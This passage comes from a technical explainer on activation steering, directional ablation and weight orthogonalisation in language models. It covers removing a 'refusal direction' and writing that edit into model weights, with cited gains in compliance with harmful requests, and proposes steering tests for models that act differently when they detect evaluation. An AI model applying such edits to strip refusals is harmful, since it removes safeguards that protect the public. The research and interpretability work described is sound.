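The curve shows how often the concept appears, but not whether the text still makes sense. As the strength increases, the text eventually stops making sense, partly because normalisation passes only the edited vector's proportions to the next layer. Without an edit, the example (4, 3, 2) becomes roughly (1.29, 0.96, 0.64). At strength 0.5, the normalised vector is (1.24, 1.13, 0.45), and at strength 20 it is (1.06, 1.37, 0.03). If the third entry carried the subject of the email, the next layer would then hardly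 receive it. At extreme strengths, every edited token in every text gives nearly the same normalised vector. Later layers can't easily repair this, because they add outputs of ordinary size to a much larger stream.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from scaling single entries inside one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat by factors of up to 100,000. The output settled towards a fixed set of token probabilities, which differed depending on the entry scaled.

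At ordinary strengths, the decline in output quality is gradual. In AxBench, answers became steadily less relevant to the user's request as strength increased, for every steering method. When Wu and colleagues steered at the earlier layers, even the concept itself eventually became less present in the answers, while at the later layers its presence mostly kept rising. Panickssery and colleagues limited the size of their multipliers after both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text worse at higher values.

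Deshpande and colleagues generated 256-token answers, longer than those in most studies, from two OLMo 2 models at ten steering strengths. As the strength increased, the answers showed more of the target behaviour but became less coherent and less varied. The loss of variety is what one would expect if a large vector outweighs the differences between prompts. The 7B model gave better results than the 32B one, so steering doesn't necessarily get easier with model size.

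Finding a good strength therefore requires trying several values and scoring the answers for quality as well as for the behaviour. Someone who raises the strength until the behaviour appears in every answer will probably set it too high.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Because an average can hide differences between questions, they measured the effect on each question separately. They took the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the points. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

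In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, meaning that the vector pushed them the wrong way. The average slope can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 1, which makes the vector look effective.

The answer format caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour in the training data, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Still, many vectors worked much better when the matching answer had one particular letter, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. "Yes" and "No" produced a similar bias. In many datasets, these format effects left most of the variation unexplained.

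The results were otherwise fairly consistent. A dataset that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors also tended to keep working when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, though steering was weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat worse where the unsteered model behaved very differently under the two prompts, which is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

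Tan and colleagues tested only two models and only multiple-choice answers, but later work supports their general findings. Braun found that estimates of the vector stabilise with fewer examples for behaviours that steer well, so a vector that keeps changing as data is added is an easily checked warning sign. *SteerCheck* (2026) lists further studies in which steering varied between models and methods, or changed when only the source of the activations changed. Anyone relying on a vector would benefit from checking its effect on individual inputs, including how many get worse results.

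### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with the obvious alternatives. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a model had to work the concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with the harmonic mean, which is 1.5 for scores of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any score is zero. For each steering method, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best using five of the instructions and computed the final score on the other five.

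| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
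| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The scores for difference in means are very low. An answer without a zero on any criterion scores at least 1, so an average of 0.322 means that at least about two-thirds of the answers scored zero on one or more criteria. Prompting improved a lot with the larger model, while adding a difference in means hardly improved.

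This seems to conflict with the Llama 2 results, where vectors often beat system prompts, but the tasks differ. AxBench took its concepts from the labels of a sparse autoencoder, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed towards particular words rather than broad abstractions. It is very easy to tell a chat model to mention a bridge, but harder to write an instruction that makes it more corrigible. Panickssery and colleagues also scored only the probability of an answer letter, so they did not penalise bad prose.

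Work from 2026 confirms the prompting baseline but revises the other results. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports a score of 1.079 for a repeat of the prompting test on Gemma 2 9B, almost exactly the original figure. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen brought sparse autoencoders close to the LoRA score by using labelled data to select and name the features. They call this a partial rebuttal. LoRA itself scored well below prompting on the larger model.

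*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) most directly challenges prompting's lead. It trains an edit to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and this edit outscored prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models. The edit scored higher because the answers expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the request. The paper also found that adding steering to a prompt consistently made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, though certain models became somewhat less coherent.

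The plain difference in means still performs far worse than a good prompt on this kind of task, but some later steering methods match prompting. Those methods all need training and lack much of the simplicity that made activation addition attractive. If the desired behaviour can be written as an instruction, prompting is the sensible first attempt, possibly supplemented with a vector.

### Conditional edits and rotations

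A fixed vector ignores how much of the behaviour is already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition: the same strength can leave the model in quite different states, depending on the context. One remedy is to add only what is missing. With a target t for the component along the unit direction r, the edit becomes

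h' = h + max(0, t − r·h)·r

For t = 7, the example with a component of 4.8 receives 2.2 units of r and becomes (5.32, 4.76, 2). A token that already has a component of 7.8 stays as it is. A program can also make the whole edit depend on a separate test, for instance by adding the formality vector only if the prompt resembles business correspondence. Miehling and colleagues call the code that makes this decision a gate. In their toolkit, activation addition and contrastive activation addition both use a gate that is always open.

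Feng and colleagues make the edit proportional to the activation instead of adding a constant. They select at most 100 individual entries that differ consistently between good and bad examples, and multiply each by a factor. Large entries therefore change more than small ones, and an entry at zero stays at zero. On a test of yes-or-no questions, changing a single entry in one attention head raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while an established method that steers whole blocks reached 73.7%. That entry was the best of the 32 they tried among the head's 128, so some of its lead may be luck. Their broader claim for the method rests on results for several models and tasks.

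Another problem is that adding a direction can change the activation's length. The example activation (4, 3, 2) has length 5.4, and adding half of v increases this to 7.7. Rotation-based methods, such as *Angular Steering* (2025), turn the activation towards the direction and keep its length. Shrinking the sum (5.5, 5, 2) back to length 5.4 gives about (3.85, 3.50, 1.40), with a component of 5.1 along r instead of 7.3. The next layer's attention part receives the same input from both versions, because normalisation removes the difference in length. But in the stream itself, keeping the original length means that the outputs of later layers count for as much as they did before the edit. Rotation can still weaken other features. In this example, the third entry fell from 2 to 1.4, and a rotation all the way to r would erase it.

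*DIAL* (2026) combines the target and the rotation. A small added network takes the instruction as input and predicts, for every token, a direction, a target and how closely to preserve the activation's original length. The networks learned different length settings for different model families, which suggests that neither plain addition nor pure rotation is best for every model.

DIAL also addresses the uneven response to strength. Ordinary vectors come from examples that either show a behaviour or don't, so the data doesn't show what "half as formal" should look like. DIAL creates intermediate examples by comparing the model's token probabilities with and without the instruction and blending the two in different proportions. In tests on concepts such as "Shakespeare", the concept score rose steadily with the requested level. Gemma 2 9B kept 96–99% of its normal speed. The training covers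 levels from 0.5 to 2, where 1 corresponds to an ordinary prompt, because the blended examples lose coherence outside that range.

### Steering in safety tests

Panickssery and colleagues proposed using steering to search for hidden failures. If a small change to the activations readily brings out a dangerous behaviour, that behaviour may also occur in use, while repeated failure to bring it out would be somewhat reassuring. Both inferences can be wrong, because a vector can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce, and a behaviour may fail to appear only because the vector is poor. Tan and colleagues found that steering hardly affected many behaviours.

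A similar experiment could help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. An evaluator would estimate a direction from prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, subtract it during a safety evaluation, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Inputs that move the wrong way are a serious problem here, because the subtraction might make the model more likely to treat some prompts as tests, and an average over all prompts would hide this. The evaluator would also need to subtract random vectors for comparison.

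Deshpande and colleagues used steering to create training data for classifiers that detect faulty answers, such as toxic, sycophantic or made-up ones. These classifiers need examples of faulty answers, but well-trained models rarely produce them. The researchers steered OLMo 2 towards four such faults, replaced the faulty answers in existing training sets with the steered ones, and trained classifiers on the result. With the best settings, the classifiers beat those trained on prompted answers for three of the four faults. Only 41 of the 136 settings did so, and the useful ones produced coherent, varied text that clearly showed the fault. The average of those three qualities predicted a classifier's performance better than the strength of the fault and coherence alone, so a developer could use it to choose settings without training a classifier for each one.

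## Removing a direction from the activations

Activation addition shifts every token by the same vector, whereas directional ablation subtracts each activation's own component along the direction, so the size of the edit varies from token to token. If h is the activation and r a unit vector, the edited activation is

h' = h − (r·h)r

The example activation (4, 3, 2) has a component of 4.8 along the formality direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying r by 4.8 gives (2.88, 3.84, 0), and subtracting this leaves (1.12, −0.84, 2). Taking the dot product of r with both sides of the formula shows that nothing remains along r:

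r·h' = r·h − (r·h)(r·r) = r·h − r·h = 0

The middle step relies on r·r = 1, which holds only for a unit vector. With the unscaled difference in means (3, 4, 0), the formula would subtract 24 × (3, 4, 0) = (72, 96, 0), which is 25 times the correct amount.

Multiplying the projection by a strength s changes how much of it the edit removes. A negative s enlarges the component. At s = 0.5, the component falls from 4.8 to 2.4, and at s = 2 it flips to −4.8. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this flip, called a Householder reflection, to switch a concept to its opposite.

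Some researchers remove several directions at once. Removing them one at a time works only if they are perpendicular. If the second direction is (1, 0, 0), removing it from (1.12, −0.84, 2) gives (0, −0.84, 2), which again has a component of −0.67 along r. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by projecting out the whole space the directions span, which leaves (0, 0, 2) in this example. Ablating a single direction is the one-dimensional case.

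### Why programs repeat the edit at every layer

Each decoder layer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can write the component back. If ablation at layer 10 leaves (1.12, −0.84, 2) and the MLP of layer 11 adds (1, 2, 0), the sum is (2.12, 1.16, 2) and its component along r is 2.2. For this reason Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction twice in every layer, before the attention part and again before the MLP. They also edited every token, because attention could otherwise copy the component from an unedited one. (Their permanent version changes the weights so that no layer can write the component at all.)

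Using one vector at every layer assumes that it represents the same thing in each, which isn't guaranteed. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* instead edits all tokens at a single layer near the middle. All information from earlier layers passes through the residual stream at that point, so none of it can bypass the edit, but later layers may still recompute the component from other features.

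Repeating the edit keeps the component at zero, but the model may still produce the behaviour another way. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed such compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred token than it did in the intact model, which partly made up for the loss. Late MLPs that normally lower this token's score also lowered it less. The researchers replaced the output of whole layers, so it is unclear how much a model compensates when it loses one direction.

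Normalisation can also compensate for ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that Rushing and Nanda traced part of this self-repair to LayerNorm and part to a small number of neurons. The arithmetic is similar for RMSNorm. Ablation shortens the example activation from 5.4 to 2.4, so normalisation divides the remaining entries by a smaller number, and the third entry reaches the next block as 1.42 instead of 0.64. The effect is usually much smaller in a real model, where one direction accounts for less of the activation's length.

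Language models also tolerate much cruder changes than removing a direction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions. Lad et al. suspect that residual connections let a model learn many short parallel paths, so that it depends little on any one of them.

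### When zero is not neutral

Directional ablation sets the component to zero, but a component of zero may not mean the behaviour is absent. In the running example, zero is well below the casual prompts' mean component of 2.8. Ablation moves a typical formal activation by 7.8 units, although only 5 units separate it from a typical casual one. It also changes casual activations that needed no edit.

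Affine ablation sets the component to a reference value c instead:

h' = h − (r·h − c)r

With the casual mean as the reference, c is 2.8. The example has a component of 4.8 along r, so the edit subtracts 2r and gives (2.80, 1.40, 2). An activation that already has a component of 2.8 does not change.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* derives this edit from the observations that typical activations often lie far from the origin and that a model's usual level of a behaviour is seldom zero. Its method, affine concept editing, also adds a multiple α of the full difference in means. The component along r then equals the mean for prompts without the behaviour at α = 0 and the mean for prompts with it at α = 1. The table shows this component after each edit.

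| Edit | Casual mean | Example token | Formal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Subtracting half the difference in means | 0.3 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine ablation (α = 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Affine concept editing with α = 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

In tests on ten models, the refusal rate depended more on α and less on the prompt than with activation addition alone. The control was imperfect, and values of α slightly below 0 or above 1 worked best.

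The reference value mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention over earlier tokens. Plain ablation made this model produce strings of digits and word fragments, whereas the affine edit produced coherent text. The researchers inspected the activations and found that removing the whole component was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2. This is clear evidence that zero can be a bad reference value, but it comes from a single recurrent model. The researchers also chose each model's layer by looking at the results, so the method may work less well on a layer chosen in advance.

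### Least-squares concept erasure

Both kinds of ablation give the two sets the same mean. Plain ablation turns the formal mean (5, 6, 1) and the casual mean (2, 2, 1) into (0.32, −0.24, 1), and affine ablation turns both into (2, 2, 1). *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that if every group has the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same prediction. The converse also holds, so equal means are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure.

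Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d

Here d is the difference in means, μ is the mean of all the activations, and w is d corrected for how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The edit moves the activation along d, as ablation does, but w determines how far. In the earlier discriminant example with the noisy second entry, w is proportional to (3, 1, 0). If the two sets are the same size, μ is (3.5, 4, 1), and the edit changes the activation (4, 3, 2) to about (3.88, 2.85, 2). A perpendicular projection to the same mean would change it more, to (4.3, 3.4, 2).

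LEACE moves both groups to the overall mean, here halfway between formal and casual. This is useful for hiding a feature from classifiers, such as a person's gender in a system that predicts professions. But a smaller edit isn't necessarily better for turning off a behaviour. In preliminary experiments, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* found that LEACE did not make refusal easier to control and often made the results worse.

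*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out a limit of this guarantee. Even when two groups have equal means, a linear score can still rank pairs drawn from them better than chance. Suppose the score is always 0 in the first group, while in the second it is −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 the rest. Both averages are 0, but the first group has the higher score in 75% of pairs. The MLPs and attention heads that read the stream are also non-linear, so they may respond to differences that a linear classifier misses.

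The LEACE paper uses its method to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information. It erases this information from the input to every layer, fitting the edits in order from the first layer. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so edits fitted separately on the unmodified model might leave some of the information in place. The erasure raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. An older eraser, which does not correct for correlations between activation entries, raised the loss to 3.24. The paper attributes the difference to damage to other features, which would have led to an overestimate of the role of parts of speech if only the older method had been used. A large effect after ablating a behaviour direction may likewise come partly from other features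 that the edit removed by accident.

### Ablation after the last layer

The effect of ablation is usually hard to calculate, because many layers process the edited activation. After the last decoder layer, only a final normalisation and the matrix that produces the token scores remain. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, derive the exact effect at this point. Apart from a positive factor that scales all the scores equally, and so never changes which token ranks first, it is

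new scores = old scores − s · √n · cos(h, r) · f

Here, n is the size of the activation, s is the strength, and cos(h, r) is the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. The vector f contains one number per vocabulary token. It depends only on the model and the direction, so the edit always affects the same tokens, and only the cosine determines how strongly it affects them in a given text.

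The edit can go wrong because activations after the last layer mostly point in a similar direction, whatever the text. If r overlaps with this shared direction, its cosine with the activations for ordinary text is far from zero, and the edit shifts the token scores at every step. Once the shift exceeds the spread of the model's own scores, the model picks the same few tokens each time. One of the models degenerated into repetition on half the test prompts.

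The overlap can also make the edit too weak. In another model, the average cosine was 0.32 on harmful requests and −0.28 on harmless ones. This gap of 0.60 separates the two kinds of request well, but because ablation sets the component to zero, it lowered the average on harmful requests by only about half the gap and raised the average on harmless ones.

Centered ablation subtracts from r its component along the shared direction and rescales the result to length 1. In the second model, the average cosines became 0.58 and 0.00. The gap hardly changed, so the correction mainly moved the zero point, as affine ablation does by changing the reference value. However, centered ablation also discards some of the separation between the two sets. The fraction that remains is √(1 − ω²), where the overlap ω is the absolute cosine between r and the shared direction. The largest overlap in the eight models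 that Dang and Ngo tested was 0.47, which leaves 88% of the separation. In the three-number example, r and the casual mean have an overlap of 0.93, so centered ablation would leave only 36% and would be a poor choice.

Dang and Ngo's formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited answer on 96% of prompts. Centring reduced the share of degenerate answers in the model that had collapsed from 50% to 1%. In the two models where plain ablation had done too little, it raised the share of answers that a classifier judged as complying with harmful requests by 29 and 46 percentage points. In the other six models, this share changed by less than 3 points. Centring also increased the share of harmless answers left largely unchanged by 12 to 40 points in the four models with an overlap above 0.3. Affine ablation at the same place sometimes had a stronger effect, but in three of those four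 models the share of harmless answers it rewrote was 39 to 46 points higher than with centring. Affine ablation keeps the part of r that overlaps with the shared direction, so its effect still varies with the size of that component from text to text.

The overlap can be computed before the model generates anything, and it ranked the eight models almost perfectly by how many harmless answers centring would preserve. The explanation of collapse has less support, since only one model collapsed. All the results are for edits made after the last layer, with the program always picking the highest-scoring token.

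Dang and Ngo repeated the experiment with four emotions, and ablation barely changed the tone of the text. Even at three times the normal strength, it removed 60% of the words for an emotion but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points, and it rewrote more than half of unrelated answers. The anger direction mainly affected closing quotation marks, so removing it moved the anger from dialogue into narration. They conclude that ablation at this point can control a behaviour that a few tokens decide, such as the opening of a refusal, but only weakens one that is spread over a whole text. Removing the opening of a refusal does not always make the model comply. In one model, the edited answers no longer opened with a refusal, but 116 of 240 still deflected the request.

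### What an ablation test shows

Researchers also ablate directions to find out whether a behaviour depends on them. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B would still ask users to clarify a request instead of answering it. The 100 prompts asked for ordinary things with a slightly awkward premise, such as a message with an unkind angle, and the model had asked for clarification on 42 of them. Jalal-Kamali split the prompts in half, estimated a difference-in-means direction at layer 40 from one half, ablated it at all 80 layers, and counted clarification requests on the other half. He then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

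| Test half | No edit | Estimated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing the direction switched 14 prompts in the first half from a clarification request to another kind of response, and 2 the other way. In the second half, the counts were 18 and 0. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result does not depend on a single lucky estimate. Adding the direction at layer 40 had the opposite effect, raising the rate of clarification requests from 40% to 86% at the highest strength.

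Removing the random directions changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, which Jalal-Kamali takes as evidence that the edit was not inert. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a tiny change in the scores can switch one token and alter everything that follows.

Ablating a random direction is also usually a much smaller edit. The activations in this model have 8,192 entries, so a random direction accounts, on average, for 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length. A direction that the model uses may account for far more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own control. Removing a random subspace had only 0.7% of the effect of removing the subspace under study, but this comparison cannot show whether the effect is specific to that subspace or could also come from removing another that the model measurably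 uses. The control also used only one random subspace.

Several studies use stricter controls:

- *SteerCheck* draws random directions from the eight main components of the activations, where the model's activations vary most. It also builds directions from the original pairs of prompts after randomly flipping the sign of each difference, which keeps the data but scrambles the labels.
- *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) estimates a control direction from two sets of harmless inputs, using the same procedure as for the real one.
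- *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which tests activation addition, matches controls by how much they disturb the output on unrelated prompts. The estimated directions still had a far larger effect on the target behaviour.

The number of random directions used for comparison also matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares each ablation with ablations of 500 random directions, which allows a p-value as low as about 0.002. A single random direction doesn't provide a distribution for calculating a p-value.

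Jalal-Kamali's results are good evidence that the component along his direction contributed to many of the clarification requests, but not that all of them depended on it, since 9 and 5 cases remained after its removal. His conclusion that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour seems fair for these prompts.

What the direction represents is less clear. A probe trained on the large model's activations predicted its clarification requests with 87% balanced accuracy, but a probe trained on the activations of a much smaller model, which had never produced these answers, still reached 72%. Jalal-Kamali attributes the smaller model's result to ambiguity in the prompts. Removing the direction might therefore make the model treat an unclear request as clear, instead of removing a tendency to ask questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* similarly notes that an effect can be specific to a direction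 even if the model also represents the behaviour in other ways.

A test that shows no effect is even harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information along other directions, or later layers may compensate. *Refit the Probe* rejects ablation of a single direction as a test of necessity. It uses iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes the direction it finds, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. It then compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Removing many directions makes it less likely that some of the information remains, but increases the risk of damaging other features.

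The replacement value also affects the outcome. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compares replacement by zero and by the dataset mean on a common scale and marks the range of ordinary activations. Jalal-Kamali set the component to zero, so part of the drop could come from pushing the activations outside that range. Repeating his test with affine ablation, with the component set to its mean over the prompts that the model answered directly, would show how much of the drop remains.

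## Writing the edit into the weights

A program can apply directional ablation by intervening in every layer each time the model runs. Someone who has the weight files can instead make the change once, by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream. Under certain conditions, the edited model computes exactly what the original would compute with the program attached.

### From an edited activation to an edited matrix

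The ablation formula h' = h − (r·h)r amounts to multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix:

h' = (I − r rᵀ)h

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The number in row i and column j of r rᵀ is the i-th entry of r times the j-th. For the formality direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the rows of I − r rᵀ are (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Attention parts and MLPs both end by multiplying an inner vector t by a matrix W, and the layer adds the product Wt to the stream. Ablating this output gives (I − r rᵀ)(Wt). Grouping makes no difference in matrix multiplication, so one can multiply the two matrices in advance and save the result in place of W:

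W' = (I − r rᵀ)W

Weight orthogonalisation removes the component along r from each column of W. Suppose that r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), that W has the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −0.5), and that t = (1, 2). The output is the first column plus twice the second, which is (1, 2, 0), and its component along r is 2.2. Orthogonalisation changes the columns to (0.64, −0.48, 1) and (−0.48, 0.36, −0.5). The same t now produces (−0.32, 0.24, 0), which has no component along r. This holds for any t, because both new columns are perpendicular to r and so is every weighted sum of them.

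The effect of the projection depends on which side of W it is applied. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) distinguishes a projection on the left, which restricts the matrix's output, from one on the right, which removes a direction from its input. If a projection on the right zeroed the second entry of t, the output would be (1, 0, 1), which still has a component of 0.6 along r.

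A square matrix can be multiplied on either side, so software may not raise an error when an edit is applied to the wrong one. In a 2026 study, Young considered a variant meant to leave a model's behaviour on chosen prompts unchanged. That guarantee requires a constraint on the input side, but Young audited the available program and found that it applied the constraint on the output side, where it gives no such guarantee. He dropped the method from the study.

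### When the stored edit equals ablation

Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence for one write to the stream at a time. Let x be the stream just before a block adds its output Wt. Ablation after the addition gives

(I − r rᵀ)(x + Wt) = (I − r rᵀ)x + W't

If x has no component along r, the projection leaves it unchanged and the right-hand side becomes x + W't, which is what the model with edited weights computes. The embeddings are the first vectors in the stream, so if they have no component along r, the same argument applies to each write in turn. Both models then have the same stream before every block, so they also compute the same t.

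The proof needs four conditions:

- The edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, which means the token embeddings, any separate position embeddings, and the output matrices of all attention parts and MLPs.
- It also covers output biases, the constant vectors that some models add to a block's output. An unedited bias of (1, 0, 0) would write a component of 0.6 for every token.
- Every layer uses the same direction at full strength.
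- The layer adds each block's output to the stream without further processing.

In practice, people often relax these conditions. The direction-based edits in Young's 2026 study change the attention and MLP output matrices but leave the embeddings unchanged. If a token's embedding is (1, 0.5, 2), its component along r is 1. Fully orthogonalised blocks cannot change this component, so it stays at 1 through the whole model, whereas run-time ablation would set it to zero.

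The equivalence also fails at partial strength, where the same setting has different effects in the two kinds of edit. Suppose the embedding has no component along r and three blocks in a row each write a component of 2.2. Halving what each matrix writes leaves 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 in the stream. Halving the component of the whole stream after each write leaves 1.1, then 1.65, then about 1.9, because it shrinks the earlier contributions again each time.

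*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two forms as mathematically identical and uses them interchangeably. One of its models, gpt-oss-20b, is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. Any expert may be selected, so the edit must change every expert's output matrix, using the same direction for all of them.

The equivalence also doesn't extend to activation patching, a common way of finding which parts of a model matter. Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. If an attention head writes 5 units along a direction on one prompt and 4 on a second, patching the first value into the run on the second prompt changes the head's contribution by 1, while deleting the contribution changes it by 4. Khemais proves that neither effect limits the size of the other, and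 constructs cases in which every single-component patch reverses the model's decision but no single-component deletion does. Patching results are therefore a poor guide to what a weight edit will do.

Editing only some matrices also makes the outcome harder to predict. Editing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, which changes the MLP's output even though its weights are unchanged. In small transformers that Khemais trained on an artificial task, subtracting the deleted contributions predicted the edited model's behaviour less well as this interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 combinations of edits). An apparent threshold in the first 14 combinations disappeared in the other 25, so the result supports a trend but not a safe cut-off.

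### Which run-time edits the weights can hold

Activation addition is the easiest edit to store if it adds the same vector to every token. Arditi and colleagues add one vector at one layer, so putting that vector in the output bias of the preceding layer's MLP has the same effect. For the formality example at strength 0.5, the bias would be (1.5, 2, 0). If the model has no output biases, this bias must be added to the model file, and the program that loads the file must support it.

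An edit that depends on the prompt, a token's position or the size of an activation needs code that runs with the model. Ablation at a single layer, rather than at all of them, also needs such code. It removes a component that all the earlier layers have built up, and that component travels from layer to layer along the residual stream's direct path, which has no weights to edit.

| Run-time edit | Can ordinary weights reproduce it? | Reason |
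|---|---|---|
| Adding one vector to every token | Yes | The vector fits in an output bias |
| Full ablation after every write, with one direction | Yes, under the four conditions | The projection merges with each output matrix |
| Affine ablation after every write, with one reference value | Yes, under the same conditions | It adds only a constant to the projection |
| Ablation at one layer | Not exactly | The stream's direct path has no weights |
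| Partial ablation after every write | Not exactly | The program shrinks earlier contributions repeatedly |
| Adding a vector only to the answer's tokens | No | The edit depends on the token's position |
| Adding a vector only if a gate opens | No | The edit depends on the prompt |
| Rotation, or topping up to a target | No | The edit depends on each activation |

A bias acts on every token, so most of the activation additions described earlier cannot be converted directly into a bias. Turner and colleagues changed only the opening tokens of the prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues changed only the tokens after the prompt. A stored version of either method would be a different intervention and would need its own test.

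### Models that normalise a block's output

The equivalence fails most clearly in post-norm models, which normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. *Transforming Rank* (2026) lists three places to normalise, which are the block's input, its output, and the stream after the addition. Normalising the input preserves the equivalence because the learned gain affects only what the block receives. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this gain can be absorbed into the block's input matrix.

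A gain on the output acts after the edited matrix, so it can reintroduce a component along r. For example, the edited output (−0.32, 0.24, 0) has no component along r. Multiplying it entry by entry by a gain of (2, 1, 1) gives (−0.64, 0.24, 0), whose component along r is −0.384 + 0.192 = −0.192. A gain with three equal entries would only rescale the output, leaving the component at zero.

RMSNorm also divides the output by its root mean square, which the calculation above leaves out. This division can enlarge a component along r that the gain has created, but it cannot create one itself. The edited output has a root mean square of only 0.23, so the component becomes about −0.83. Without the edit, the block would have written about 2.17, so the edit still has a large effect but no longer brings the component to zero. Normalisation also changes a constant stored in an output bias, rescaling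 it by an amount that varies between tokens.

Run-time ablation acts on the stream after these steps, so it still removes the whole component. A good result from run-time ablation in a post-norm model therefore doesn't show that the corresponding weight edit will work as well.

This affected four of the eight main models in Young's 2026 study: Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1. Young did not measure the leftover component along r directly, but he ran a control version of one edit that took the gains into account. In all four models, the refusal rate was lower with the control than with the ordinary version, by 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points. He concludes that the leftover component matters for that edit, although each figure comes from a single search per model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The leftover component also complicates comparisons between models, because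 one may keep more of a behaviour than another due to where it normalises, even if both represent the behaviour in the same way.

### What the variants try to protect

The basic edit removes everything that a matrix writes along r, including any part that other features use. Several variants are designed to limit the side effects, and people usually choose them because of capability loss after edits.

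**Partial strength** removes only a fraction s of what the matrix writes along r. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) gives the formula as W' = W − s·r(rᵀW), with a different letter for the strength. At s = 0.5, the example output becomes (0.34, 1.12, 0) and keeps half its component along r. A feature that overlaps with r then loses less, but the targeted behaviour may also survive. The strength can vary by layer, so an edit can be weaker where it does more harm. Whether partial strength gives a better trade-off than choosing a cleaner direction depends on the model and has to be measured.

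**Norm preservation** stretches the rows of the edited matrix back to their original lengths. Each row produces one entry of the output, and a longer row tends to produce a larger entry. Orthogonalisation shortens the first row of the example matrix from 1 to 0.8 and the second from 1 to 0.6, while the third keeps its length. Restoring the lengths is meant to keep the inputs to later layers about as large as they were in training, so that the edit changes the output's direction more than its scale.

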